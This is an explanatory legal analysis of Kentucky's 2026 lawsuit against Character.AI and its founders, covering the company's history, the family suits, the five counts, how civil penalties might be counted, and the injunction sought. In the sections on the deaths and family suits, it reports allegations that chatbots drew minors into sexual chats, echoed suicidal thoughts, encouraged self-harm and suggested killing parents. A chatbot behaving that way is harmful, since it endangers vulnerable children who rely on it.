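# Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI: the penalties and injunction sought, and the case against its founders

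## The company, its founders and the suit Kentucky filed

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed *Commonwealth v. Character Technologies*, a civil lawsuit, in Franklin Circuit Court on 8 January 2026. The defendants are Character Technologies, the California company that makes the chatbot app Character.AI, and its two founders, the engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana (De Freitas). Coleman alleges that the company presented the app as safe while its chatbots drew children into sexual conversations and encouraged some of them to hurt themselves. He wants the court to stop this conduct, impose civil penalties and take away what the defendants earned from it. The company has since filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In December, Dent reported on the sale of the rest of the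 business in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026).

### What Character.AI is

Character.AI is a website and phone app where people chat with "characters", which can be celebrities, historical figures, television characters or people the user has made up. Whoever creates a character supplies a name, a description and sample dialogue. The replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It uses the description and the chat so far to predict what the character would say. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the company built the product for entertainment, not factual accuracy, and added spoken conversations in June 2024.

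The usage figures Coleman cites are rough because they come from press coverage and a statistics website. They are over 20 million users a month, more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month, and over 100 million characters by August 2025. Average use is therefore around 100 minutes per person per month, which isn't much, but the average doesn't show how much time heavy users spend, and the lawsuits are about heavy users. The app is free, and since May 2023 the company has also sold a subscription, c.ai+, for $9.99 a month.

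### From Google to Character.AI and back

Shazeer was already well known in the field before Character.AI. At Google he co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. De Freitas, with Shazeer's help, invented a Google chatbot called Meena, and both men were principal engineers on LaMDA, a Google language model for open-ended conversation. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Google declined to release either system because of safety concerns. *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*, a Wall Street Journal article (Kruppa and Thomas, 2024), traces Shazeer's departure in 2021 to Google's refusal to release a chatbot. Shazeer told an interviewer in April 2023 that large companies worry about "products that can say anything" and that a startup can move faster. The founders' knowledge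 of the risks when they left matters a great deal to the personal case against them.

The complaint's dates conflict. Coleman says Google made its decision on LaMDA after June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that the model showed signs of sentience, and that Shazeer and De Freitas left Google after that. But the complaint also says they founded Character Technologies in 2021, and Huang, writing in The Information, gives the month as November 2021. So the founders had been gone for at least half a year when Lemoine made his claim. The allegation about Meena doesn't depend on the Lemoine episode, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

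The company opened its website to the public on or about 16 September 2022 and released its iPhone and Android apps on or about 23 May 2023. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

In August 2024 Google rehired both founders without buying the company. According to Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO*, Google got a non-exclusive license to the company's language model technology, Shazeer and De Freitas joined Google with part of the research team, and the company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 30 of roughly 130 employees went to Google, and that the company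 was to stop building its own models and use open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Investors got $88 a share, around two and a half times the price in the last funding round.

The reported price comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. Kruppa and Thomas put it at $2.7 billion, and the passage in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* puts it at "around" that sum. The figure looks about right, since two and a half times a $1 billion valuation is $2.5 billion. One of the Journal's sources said only that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake, in a part of the article that the blogger paserbyp (2024) reposted. Nobody seems to have reported what De Freitas received, though Kentucky alleges that he also held equity in the company.

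Shazeer has since left Google, announcing in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls the 2024 deal a total failure because Google got less than two years of Shazeer's work and Character Technologies lost its best people just as it faced a wave of safety lawsuits. Siegler concedes that the safety problems predated the deal, and the dates support this.

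### Two deaths and the families' lawsuits

Families sued Character.AI before Kentucky did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought a wrongful death case in federal court in Florida over her son, Sewell Setzer III, and the Kentucky Attorney General retells her account at length. Sewell was 14 when he started using the app. Within a month or two his parents saw him withdraw to his bedroom. He had trouble at school and was diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. He paid for the monthly subscription. He had sexual conversations with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, "Dany", and couldn't go a day without it. When he typed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot's replies echoed them. According to the police report, the last thing he did was tell "Dany" that he was coming home. He died by suicide seconds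 after the reply appeared.

In written testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) accused the makers of such products of designing them to hook children, with human-like mannerisms, constant flattery and a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of the child.

The other death was that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents sued in Colorado in September 2025. She chatted most with "Hero", a character from a video game, and in October 2023 she told it she was planning to write her suicide letter. She died on 8 November 2023, nine months before the Google deal, while Shazeer and De Freitas were still in charge. Coleman cites a report by the CBS program *60 Minutes* that she had mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help.

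Other families sued over injuries short of death. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* covers a Texas case from December 2024. Fortune (2026) describes a claim that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to screen time limits. A mother who testified to the Senate as Doe (2025) said her son stopped eating, lost 20 pounds, had daily panic attacks and cut his arm in front of his siblings. Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado (including the Peralta case) and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

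News emerged on 7 January 2026 that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle the family cases. Kentucky sued the next day. The timing looks like a coincidence, since Coleman's lawyers were already collecting web citations for their complaint in October 2025. Kentucky wasn't a party to the family suits, so the settlements did not affect its claims.

### What the company changed in 2024 and 2025

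The company announced its first big set of safety measures on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. Certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would trigger a pop-up pointing to a suicide prevention line. The company also adjusted the model for minors to make suggestive content less likely, promised better detection of messages that broke its rules, reworded the reminder that the AI is not a person, and added a notice after an hour of continuous use.

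In December 2024 Character.AI limited minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed and stopped them from creating public characters. It still allowed characters that called themselves "therapist" or "doctor", but gave them a stronger disclaimer. In March 2025 it introduced Parental Insights, a report that showed parents how long a teenager spent on the app and with which characters, but not what the conversations contained. Journalists soon found that a child could get around it by changing the email address on the account.

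The largest change came on 29 October 2025, when the company announced it would remove open-ended chat (free-form conversation with a character) for users under 18. It set a deadline of 25 November, though other passages of the complaint give 24 November. Minors kept other features, including "Stories", in which a user sets up a scene and watches characters play it out.

Kentucky and the company dispute how much these voluntary steps achieved. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever birthdate a user typed in, that children can still reach open-ended chat with a false one, and that the company could reverse all of the steps at any time. He points out that *60 Minutes* researchers got in with a fake age even after the October announcement. The Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* quotes the company's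 response that removing open-ended chat went "much further than the law requires". A spokesperson also complained that the company had been talking with Coleman's office for months before he sued. Kentucky's point about reversibility seems to me the harder one to answer, because a promise on a company blog does not bind the company as a court order would.

### What kind of case this is

Coleman is suing on behalf of Kentucky rather than any child. He relies mainly on the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA), which forbids unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in business. It allows the attorney general to sue when he has reason to believe that someone has used, is using or is about to use such a practice, and that suing would serve the public interest. He also invokes *parens patriae*, the doctrine that a state may sue to protect the well-being of its residents.

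The families who sued claimed negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, according to Fortune. A plaintiff who claims negligence or wrongful death has to connect the product to a particular person's injury, and the damages compensate for that injury. Kentucky instead has to prove that the defendants engaged in an unlawful practice, and it can win a civil penalty without proving that anyone lost anything. This explains why the public version of the complaint names no Kentucky child. The named deaths happened elsewhere, but Coleman claims that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians use the app, thousands of them under 18, according to the Kentucky Lantern.

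Kentucky's suit is a civil case. The state has charged nobody with a crime, and a win would not send anyone to prison or give anyone a criminal record. Kentucky must meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, that a claim is more likely true than not, rather than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The Kentucky Attorney General also asserts sovereign immunity, the state's protection against being sued, to prevent the defendants from bringing counterclaims. He pleads only state law and disclaims every federal claim to keep the case out of federal court. He argues in advance that Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't apply because the company's own model writes the chatbots' replies.

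Kentucky's suit was the first chatbot harm case brought by any state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), and came a month after 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards. Swift (2026), in *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*, more cautiously attributes the claim to the state itself. Pennsylvania then sued Character.AI in May 2026, citing its law against practicing medicine without a license. Florida later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The "first" in the title of the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* refers only to OpenAI, so it doesn't contradict Kentucky's claim.

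### The five counts and what each one asks for

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a lawbreaker to pay the state as punishment. The Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA) allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each willful violation. Restitution returns to consumers what they lost or paid, such as subscription fees. Disgorgement requires the defendant to give up the profits of unlawful conduct. A permanent injunction is a final court order to do something or stop doing it, enforced by further penalties. A declaration, or declaratory judgment, settles what the law is between the parties but doesn't by itself make anyone pay or stop.

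| Count | Legal basis | Conduct alleged | Money sought | Order or declaration sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Deceptive and unfair practices | KCPA | Presenting the app as safe for minors and hiding its dangers | Civil penalties, restitution | Injunction |
| II. Exploitation of children's data | KCPA | Drawing personal disclosures out of children and using them to train the model and earn subscription revenue | Civil penalties, restitution | Injunction |
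| III. Consumer data law | Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act | Processing minors' data without verifiable parental consent | None | Declaration and injunction |
| IV. Privacy protections | State privacy statutes and constitution | Collecting and storing children's chat logs without consent or adequate security | Civil penalties | Injunction |
| V. Unjust enrichment | Kentucky common law | Keeping profits from minors' data and from subscriptions obtained by deception | Disgorgement | None beyond the order to pay |

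Count I, the most important claim, alleges both deception and unfairness. To show deception, Kentucky Attorney General Coleman compares public statements with what the chatbots allegedly produced. Shazeer said in January 2023 that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed", and by early 2024 the company's website promised that it "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". On unfairness, Coleman argues that the practices caused harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that they offend Kentucky's public policy. He could in principle win on unfairness even if a court found all the public statements too vague to be deceptive.

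Coleman seeks no money under Count III because the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before he filed, so there was almost no past conduct for it to cover. The count appears to have been drafted earlier, since he still writes in the 8 January filing that the defendants' conduct "will violate" the act once it takes effect.

The counts also don't quite match the list of requests at the end of the complaint. Kentucky seeks restitution in Counts I and II, but the list doesn't mention it and has only a catch-all for other relief. Kentucky seeks civil penalties in Count IV, but the only penalty on the list is under the KCPA. The list adds a declaration that the defendants willfully broke the KCPA, along with legal costs, attorneys' fees, interest and a jury trial. All five counts are against "Defendants" together, with no separate count for Shazeer or De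 Freitas, so Kentucky formally seeks the same relief from both men as from their former company.

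## The money Kentucky asked for: how the penalties would be counted

Coleman never said how much money he wants in total from the defendants. Four of the requests at the end of his complaint, D to G, concern money, and the only dollar figure in them is $2,000 for each willful violation of the KCPA. The total therefore depends mostly on how many violations a court finds, which could be six or several hundred thousand on the same facts.

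### The four money requests

In Item D, Kentucky Attorney General Coleman asks for a flat civil penalty of $2,000 per willful violation under KRS 367.990(2). That is the most a court can award. The version in force when he sued, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *367.990 Penalties* (2025), allows a penalty of "not more than" $2,000 per violation, and Coleman himself writes "up to $2,000" earlier in the complaint. A judge who finds a willful violation can therefore set a lower penalty. Legal Reader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026) mistakenly reports that the state requested "at least $2,000" per violation, which would make the figure a minimum.

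In item E, Kentucky asks for disgorgement of "all of Defendants' ill-gotten gains". Count V, the unjust enrichment claim behind this request, is narrower. There, Coleman describes the gains as profits from Kentucky minors' data and from subscription fees that the defendants got through deception. Read broadly, item E could cover everything the company and its founders made from the app. A reading limited to the gains described in Count V seems more likely to succeed, because that claim rests on benefits that Kentucky residents gave the defendants.

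The difference matters most for the Google deal of August 2024, reportedly priced at $2.7 billion. Coleman alleges that the defendants trained their model on children's conversations, and Google licensed the company's model technology. Kentucky could therefore argue that some of Google's money came from children's data. But Kentucky has about 1.3% of the US population, and just under 10% of the app's US accounts belong to users who gave an age under 18. Even if Google had paid only for user data, and every user were American, the share attributable to Kentucky's minors would be about $3.4 million. Google also got the founders and much of the research team, so a realistic share would be far smaller.

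Restitution is missing from the list, though Coleman asks for it in Counts I and II. The omission probably does no harm, since the request is explicit in those counts and there isn't much money at stake. A Kentuckian who took out the $9.99 subscription when it launched in May 2023 and kept it until the state sued would have paid about $320. A single $2,000 penalty is worth more than six such refunds, and people who used only the free version have no fees to recover. Restitution also overlaps with disgorgement, because a subscription fee is both the consumer's loss and the company's gain, and a court would have to avoid taking the same $320 twice. In Count V, Coleman asks that the gains go to the state "or as otherwise directed by the Court", so a judge could direct them to subscribers.

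Item F covers costs and attorneys' fees. The fees could be substantial, since lawyers from Motley Rice, a private firm, signed the complaint alongside the attorney general's staff. The firm played a lead role in the opioid and social media addiction lawsuits, according to O'Melveny lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government. Coleman cites no statute for this request, and KRS 367.990 does not provide for fees in a KCPA case. The state's data protection act allows the attorney general to recover investigation expenses, court costs and attorney's fees in a suit under that act, according to Kentucky Revised Statutes (2025). Coleman therefore has a clear basis for fees under Count III, but a less clear basis under the other four counts.

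The data protection act also allows damages of up to $7,500 for each "continued violation", nearly four times the KCPA maximum. Coleman does not seek these damages because the act was only a week old when he sued.

Item G asks for prejudgment interest, which compensates a party for the time it waits before winning a judgment. This suits refunds and profits better than penalties, because interest can be calculated from the date and amount of a subscription fee, but a penalty has no amount until a judge sets one.

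### What makes a violation willful

Kentucky can get a penalty for a breach of the KCPA only if a court finds that the person acted willfully. The legislature didn't define that word, but courts have, most usefully in the Kentucky Court of Appeals' decision in *American National University of Kentucky, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2019).

American National was a career college with six Kentucky campuses. From January 2008 its website listed an "employment rate" that counted graduates working in any job, even one unrelated to their studies. The rate was usually well above the placement rate the college reported to its accreditor, and the website didn't explain the difference. The attorney general sued under the same penalty provision Coleman now cites.

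Borrowing from *Black's Law Dictionary*, the court held that a misleading advertisement is willful if the advertiser had a conscious wrong purpose or showed "at least inexcusable carelessness". It rejected the college's argument that a willful violation requires an intent to deceive or injure consumers. The college also wanted the state to meet a higher standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, but the court applied the ordinary civil standard.

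Both holdings help Coleman. He can argue that the company was inexcusably careless to keep promising safety while complaints came in, without proving that Shazeer, De Freitas or anyone else there wanted to mislead parents. His examples include a user's report to the company's help center in March 2025, which got an automated reply, and a minor's complaint in June 2025. The January version of the legal complaint blacks out what they wrote.

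The case could also help Character.AI. In February 2011 the college added an explanation of how it calculated its employment rate. The trial judge found that the college was still breaking the law with the revised page, but no longer willfully, and set no penalty for the seven months the page stayed up. Character.AI could similarly argue that its conduct was not willful after October 2024, when it began adding pop-ups and stronger disclaimers, even if those measures were inadequate.

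Coleman can reasonably answer that the company kept making new promises. Three of the public statements he lists come from Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, between July and October 2025. In the last, Anand talked about building "the safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment. The comparison with the college is limited because the college explained a misleading number, while Anand made new claims about safety.

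The penalty section sets two other maximums, but neither adds to what Kentucky requested in January. One is $10,000 for conduct directed at someone aged 60 or older, if the defendant knew or should have known that the person was substantially more vulnerable than other people. The section has no equivalent for children, so the ordinary $2,000 maximum applies in a case about harm to children.

The other maximum is $25,000 for each violation of an injunction in a KCPA case. Coleman mentions it in Count I but leaves it out of his closing list, which makes sense because there was no injunction to violate when he filed. To get the money, the attorney general would have to petition the court that issued the injunction and show that the defendant had violated it, but he wouldn't have to show that the violation was willful.

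### How Kentucky courts have counted

The statute in force when Coleman sued didn't specify how to count violations. If a company left one misleading sentence on its website for three years and a million people read it, a lawyer could count one violation, about 1,100 (one a day) or a million.

Kentucky's biggest consumer protection awards don't settle how penalties would be counted in the Character.AI case. In the 2000s the state sued 47 drug makers, alleging that they had defrauded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, by inflating prices. *Kentucky Gets $16 million Judgment From Sandoz* (2009), an Associated Press story in Pharmaceutical Processing World, reports that a jury in Franklin County, where the Character.AI case is pending, returned a $16 million judgment against the generic drug maker Sandoz. Sandoz appealed, so the state may have ended up with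 a different amount. *Kentucky v. Glaxo* (2009), a trial summary from CVN, a company that films court proceedings, lists a $14.7 million judgment against AstraZeneca and a $661,860 verdict against Glaxo.

The Glaxo award was for compensatory damages under the consumer protection statute. A jury can calculate such damages from the plaintiff's losses without deciding what counts as one violation. Coleman asks for no damages in the Character.AI case, so he can't avoid the counting problem that way.

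In American National, the attorney general asked for the $2,000 maximum for every day the employment rate was online. The trial judge agreed to count violations by the day but imposed only $20 for each, a total of $22,960 over 1,148 days. The maximum penalty would have been about $2.3 million.

The Kentucky Court of Appeals rejected the daily count. Legislators had set a penalty of up to $200 a day for a different offense in the same section of the statute, so they knew how to impose a daily penalty and hadn't done so here. The attorney general relied on cases from other states in which courts had counted each appearance of a newspaper or television advertisement. The judges thought those cases were different because an advertiser makes a new decision each time an advertisement runs, while a web page stays up without anyone deciding anything further.

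The judges required each violation to rest on a separate, affirmative act or decision by the defendant. For online material, they adapted a principle from defamation law that makes a publisher liable once for publishing something and again for republishing it. The original posting is one violation, and each later edit that adds or changes substantive material related to the misleading claim can be another. Technical changes and unrelated edits don't count. The court also rejected the college's argument that it had committed one violation at most. Because the attorney general alleged hundreds of edits to the relevant part of the website, the judges sent the case back for the trial judge to count those that qualified as violations.

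For Character.AI, public statements are the easiest thing to count this way. Coleman lists six, beginning with Shazeer's remark in January 2023 about lonely and depressed people. One is a policy that promises to keep out twelve kinds of content, from harassment to deepfakes, but posting it looks like a single act. Substantive revisions to the company's safety pages would add to the six. So would marketing emails, since someone decides to send each mailing. Coleman mentions one email that reached a reporter in January 2025.

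Omissions are harder to count. Coleman lists eight things the company allegedly never told Kentuckians, including that its chatbots would encourage self-harm and that it had no effective age checks. Staying silent isn't an affirmative act, and under the 2019 reasoning the number of violations doesn't grow with each year of silence. Kentucky would do better to tie each omission to a statement or product launch that should have included the warning.

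Counting by user is even harder because once the company decided to open the app to the public, the software accepted each new account automatically. This is more like leaving a web page up than running an advertisement again.

Kentucky could reply that a chatbot, unlike a static page, produces new text for every child. To get around Section 230, Coleman already argues that the company's own model generates the replies. If the company is the author of each reply, each harmful reply might count as a new publication. But the court required a conscious act or decision, and no employee decides the text of each reply. Under the 2019 ruling, a per-user or per-chat count seems hard to win.

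### The legislature changes the rule

Kentucky changed how it counts penalties on 27 April 2026, less than four months after Coleman sued. The change is in the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 869* (2026), a long fiscal bill that deals mostly with tax credits. Governor Andy Beshear, who signed the bill, had been attorney general when the state lost its argument for daily penalties in the American National appeal.

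Nearly identical language had appeared on 1 April in a draft of another bill, SB 198, Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to operations in the Office of the Attorney General* (2026). The draft listed deterring consumer protection violations as a reason for the change to take effect immediately. SB 198 isn't among the year's new laws in Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *General Assembly Action 2026 Regular Session* (2026), but House Bill 869 is. Both chambers approved House Bill 869's final text on the last day of the session. The official summary describes the penalty provision as establishing "caps", which is a bit misleading, because the provision keeps the same dollar maximums and changes how many times a court can apply them.

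The amended section, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *367.990 Penalties*, makes an unlawful practice a separate violation for each of the following:

- each consumer at whom the defendant directed it, whether or not that person lost money
- each transaction that involved it, including each advertisement and each communication
- each separately identifiable practice, even within one transaction or against one consumer

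If the state can't link a continuing practice to particular people or transactions, each day of the practice counts as a violation. This reverses the 2019 ruling on daily counting for such practices. The reference to each communication comes close to describing a chat.

The provision doesn't make clear how the categories combine. If one child had ten chats, with two unlawful practices in each, counting each practice once for that child would give two violations, or $4,000. Counting each practice in each chat would give 20, or $40,000. The legislators told courts to read the provision liberally and not to treat it as limiting how violations can be counted, which leaves room for the larger figure.

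The newer version of the law also lists what a judge or jury may consider in setting the amount per violation: good or bad faith, the severity of the injury, ability to pay, profit from the conduct, how long the conduct lasted, deterrence, and earlier violations. The older version had no such list.

Kentucky probably can't use the new counting rules against Character.AI for most of the period in the complaint. Kentucky courts don't apply a statute to past events unless the legislature expressly says so. House Bill 869 is retroactive "in part" to 1 July 2025, but the only item in its official summary that mentions that date concerns payments to fire districts. The new rules therefore probably apply only from 27 April 2026.

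The state has two ways around this. It could argue that the amendment only clarifies what "violation" had always meant, though that is hard to argue for daily penalties, which the Court of Appeals had already ruled out. Or it could rely on what the company did after 27 April, while the app was still running. But the company had announced the previous autumn that it was ending open-ended chat for declared minors, so the counting rule most favorable to Kentucky would cover the period when, at least on paper, the company restricted children the most. Coleman would have to prove his allegation that children were still getting in with false birthdates.

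Anyone who looks up the law that Coleman cites may read the wrong provision, because the amendment moved the willful-violation penalty from subsection (2) to subsection (26). Subsection (2) now makes it a misdemeanor to destroy or falsify documents during an investigation.

### What the total could be

Account figures that became public later in the case allow a rough estimate. Character.AI had 21.6 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. If Kentucky's share of those accounts matches its 1.3% share of the US population, the state had 280,800 accounts, 27,300 of them held by declared minors. The table multiplies these counts, and the counts for two other possible units, by the $2,000 maximum and by the $20 that the American National trial judge chose.

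| One violation per | Number | At $2,000 each | At $20 each | Under the 2019 ruling | Under the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety statement listed in the complaint | 6 | $12,000 | $120 | Fits | Fits |
| Day from the website's launch to the lawsuit | About 1,210 | $2.4 million | $24,200 | Rejected | Allowed for some continuing practices |
| Kentucky account with a declared age under 18 | 27,300 | $54.6 million | $546,000 | Doubtful | Fits, if each account is a consumer |
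| Kentucky account of any age | 280,800 | $561.6 million | $5.6 million | Doubtful | Fits, if the practice reached every account holder |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and Kentucky has not endorsed any of them. At the $2,000 maximum, the largest total in the table is 46,800 times the smallest, solely because of a difference in what counts as one violation.

The account-based rows are probably too high, because people open several accounts or abandon them. Coleman himself describes a smaller Kentucky audience of tens of thousands of users, thousands of them under 18. If "thousands" means between 1,000 and 10,000 children, one violation per child gives between $2 million and $20 million, well below $54.6 million. However, the declared-minor figure undercounts children by leaving out those who claimed to be adults. The state says that lying about age was easy, but the number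 of Kentucky children who did so is unknown.

Counting violations by chat instead of by account would raise the maximum penalty. If each of the 27,300 accounts had only ten chats that broke the law, the maximum would be $546 million. But Kentucky would need evidence of what those chats contained, which would be much harder to get than a count of accounts.

The table also assumes a single penalty for each violation, although there are three defendants. The statute attaches the penalty to "a person" who willfully used an unlawful practice, so a court might set separate amounts for the company, Shazeer and De Freitas. It would first have to find that each had acted willfully. Coleman doesn't say how he would divide the penalties among them. Kentucky might also be unable to collect anything from a bankrupt company.

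### New Mexico's verdict and the excessive fines objection

In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury set civil penalties of $375 million in a child safety case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, after finding that the company had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. New Mexico allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. At Kentucky's maximum, 75,000 violations would come to $150 million.

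The New Mexico verdict is evidence that jurors will find tens of thousands of violations when the law lets them, but a Kentucky court might not be able to. The New Mexico jury applied a different statute and wasn't bound by the 2019 Kentucky ruling that ties each violation to a separate act. Kentucky has more than twice New Mexico's population, which would matter if courts counted violations by the number of people affected, but Character.AI's audience is far smaller than Meta's.

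A penalty on that scale would face a constitutional objection. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the US Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this limit applies to the states. The usual test, from *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), is whether the amount is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. Character Technologies could say that a per-account penalty charges it $2,000 for a teenager who opened the app once, chatted about homework and never saw anything harmful. The amended statute may help the company here, because legislators wrote that the penalties "are intended to punish and deter", which makes it harder to argue that the ban on excessive fines doesn't apply.

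Kentucky would reply that $2,000 is a modest maximum, that the total gets large only because the company reached so many people, and that limiting the total would favor the companies that misled the most people. The Kentucky Court of Appeals had some sympathy for similar reasoning. It quoted a 1975 US Supreme Court decision about the danger that companies will treat penalties as an acceptable cost of breaking the law, and said that trial courts therefore need some flexibility in counting.

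If Kentucky proves its allegations about suicide and sexual content, the defendants would have only a weak argument that $12,000, or even $2.4 million, is disproportionate. They would have a serious argument against $561.6 million, most of which would be for adult accounts in a case about children. A judge can avoid this problem by finding many violations and setting a small penalty for each, as the trial judge did in American National. At $20 each, the penalty for all 280,800 accounts would be $5.6 million.

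## The injunction Kentucky asked for: what it would forbid and whom it would bind

Besides money, Coleman wants a permanent injunction against the company and both founders. The order he asks for is much weaker than his description of what it should achieve.

### The rhetoric and the request

In the body of the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General writes that the injunction should "ensure that Character.AI's technology is safe going forward", and he wants the defendants made to "durably fix" their product. He quotes a 2023 letter in which 54 attorneys general warned that AI had already breached the walls of the city, and he calls Character.AI a "defective and inherently dangerous technology".

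Coleman asks for an injunction in two items of his closing list. Item B would permanently forbid false, misleading, deceptive or unfair practices in the creation, design, promotion and distribution of Character.AI in Kentucky. Item C would forbid the defendants to continue conduct that violates the KCPA. The two overlap almost completely, except that item C doesn't name the app and so could in theory apply to another product the defendants make. Neither item mentions safety, and Coleman doesn't ask the court to shut Character.AI down or require particular safety features.

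Some coverage made the request sound more drastic. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* describes an order barring the company from continuing to deploy "dangerous technology", which would amount to a shutdown. The title of State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* also suggests a shutdown, but the article mentions only "injunctive relief". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, is probably closest to what Coleman wants. It describes an injunction requiring changes to the company's practices, though it wrongly adds that he is seeking damages.

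A partial shutdown is still possible under item B. A judge who decided that offering open-ended chat to children was itself an unfair practice could forbid it in Kentucky. But the KCPA, as reproduced by USLegal, defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", so Kentucky would have to prove something worse than a careless business decision.

Coleman is more specific about children's data, but only in the individual counts. In Count III he asks for an order against processing that breaks the state's data protection act, and in Count IV he asks for an order to prevent "further misuse or collection of minors' data". Items B and C omit the laws behind those counts, so a judge would have to grant these orders under the list's catch-all request for other relief.

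### No request for an immediate order

A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, which can take years. Coleman could have sought faster relief under KRS 367.190, the injunction section of the KCPA, which lets the attorney general immediately seek a restraining order or a temporary injunction. The court must grant a restraining order "whenever it reasonably appears" that an unlawful practice will cause someone immediate harm. A defendant can then ask the court to dissolve it. The order lapses if the judge doesn't hold a hearing within five business days, unless the defendant causes the delay.

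Coleman's January filing contains no motion for either kind of order, only one to keep the unredacted complaint under seal. An October Reuters report, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), doesn't mention a temporary order either, but the docket could still contain a motion that the report left out.

This is hard to reconcile with Coleman's claim that children were still in danger. He may have decided against an early motion because the company had just closed open-ended chat to users who said they were minors, which made immediate harm harder to show, or because losing the motion would have hurt the rest of the case. He gives no reason in the complaint.

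### What Kentucky has to prove

The attorney general can sue in the public interest if he has reason to believe that someone broke the KCPA, but he has to prove the violation to win a permanent injunction.

Kentucky Revised Statutes section 367.190 expressly exempts the attorney general from proving two things that courts usually require before they issue an injunction. One is irreparable harm, meaning harm that no later payment could undo. The other is that the law offers no adequate alternative, such as damages.

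The section doesn't mention willfulness either, so Kentucky could lose on penalties and still get its injunction. In the American National case, the college's revised web page was found to be unlawful but no longer a willful violation. With a similar finding about Character.AI, the court could still order changes to the app.

The defendants may object to the venue. Under KRS 367.190 the attorney general can sue where the defendant lives or has its main office, or where the unlawful practice happened, but he can sue in Franklin Circuit Court without one of those connections only "with consent of the parties". Coleman relies on a different venue statute, based on where the injury occurred. He could also argue that people in Franklin County used the app, so the practice happened there. Even if he lost on venue, the case would probably move to another county and continue.

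### Why courts distrust an order to obey the law

An injunction that copied items B and C would do little more than order the defendants to follow the KCPA, which they already have to do. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), the US Supreme Court rejected an order of this kind against a newspaper publisher that had refused to bargain with a union. The Court held that one violation didn't justify a general command to obey the whole labor statute. Kentucky's civil procedure rules also require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to the complaint.

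Fairness is the main reason for this. Violating an injunction can cost $25,000 instead of $2,000, even if the violation isn't willful. A general order would therefore raise the penalty for any future consumer law violation, including one that had nothing to do with children or chatbots, and the company would learn what the order prohibited only after violating it.

Coleman's request can still succeed despite its vague wording, because a judge writes the final terms after hearing the evidence, and both sides can propose drafts. The vagueness even helped Coleman in January, since he didn't have to commit to a design for a product he was still learning about. But neither the company nor the public could tell what a "durable" fix would involve.

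It is also unclear whether the statute lets a court order age checks. KRS 367.190 provides for injunctions "to prohibit the use of" an unlawful practice, and an age check is something the company would have to build. A judge could probably get around this by forbidding the company to offer open-ended chat to any Kentucky user whose age it hadn't checked.

### Terms the allegations could support

Coleman's factual allegations suggest specific terms for the injunction. The table lists each possible term, the allegation behind it, and the difficulty a judge would face in writing it.

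| Possible term | Allegation behind it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks before open-ended chat | Children got in with false birthdates | How accurate a check must be, and how much data adults must hand over |
| Parental controls | Parents saw the time spent and the characters used, but not the content | How much of a teenager's chats a parent should see |
| Content filters | A chatbot promoted extreme dieting to a user with a declared age of 16 | No filter catches everything |
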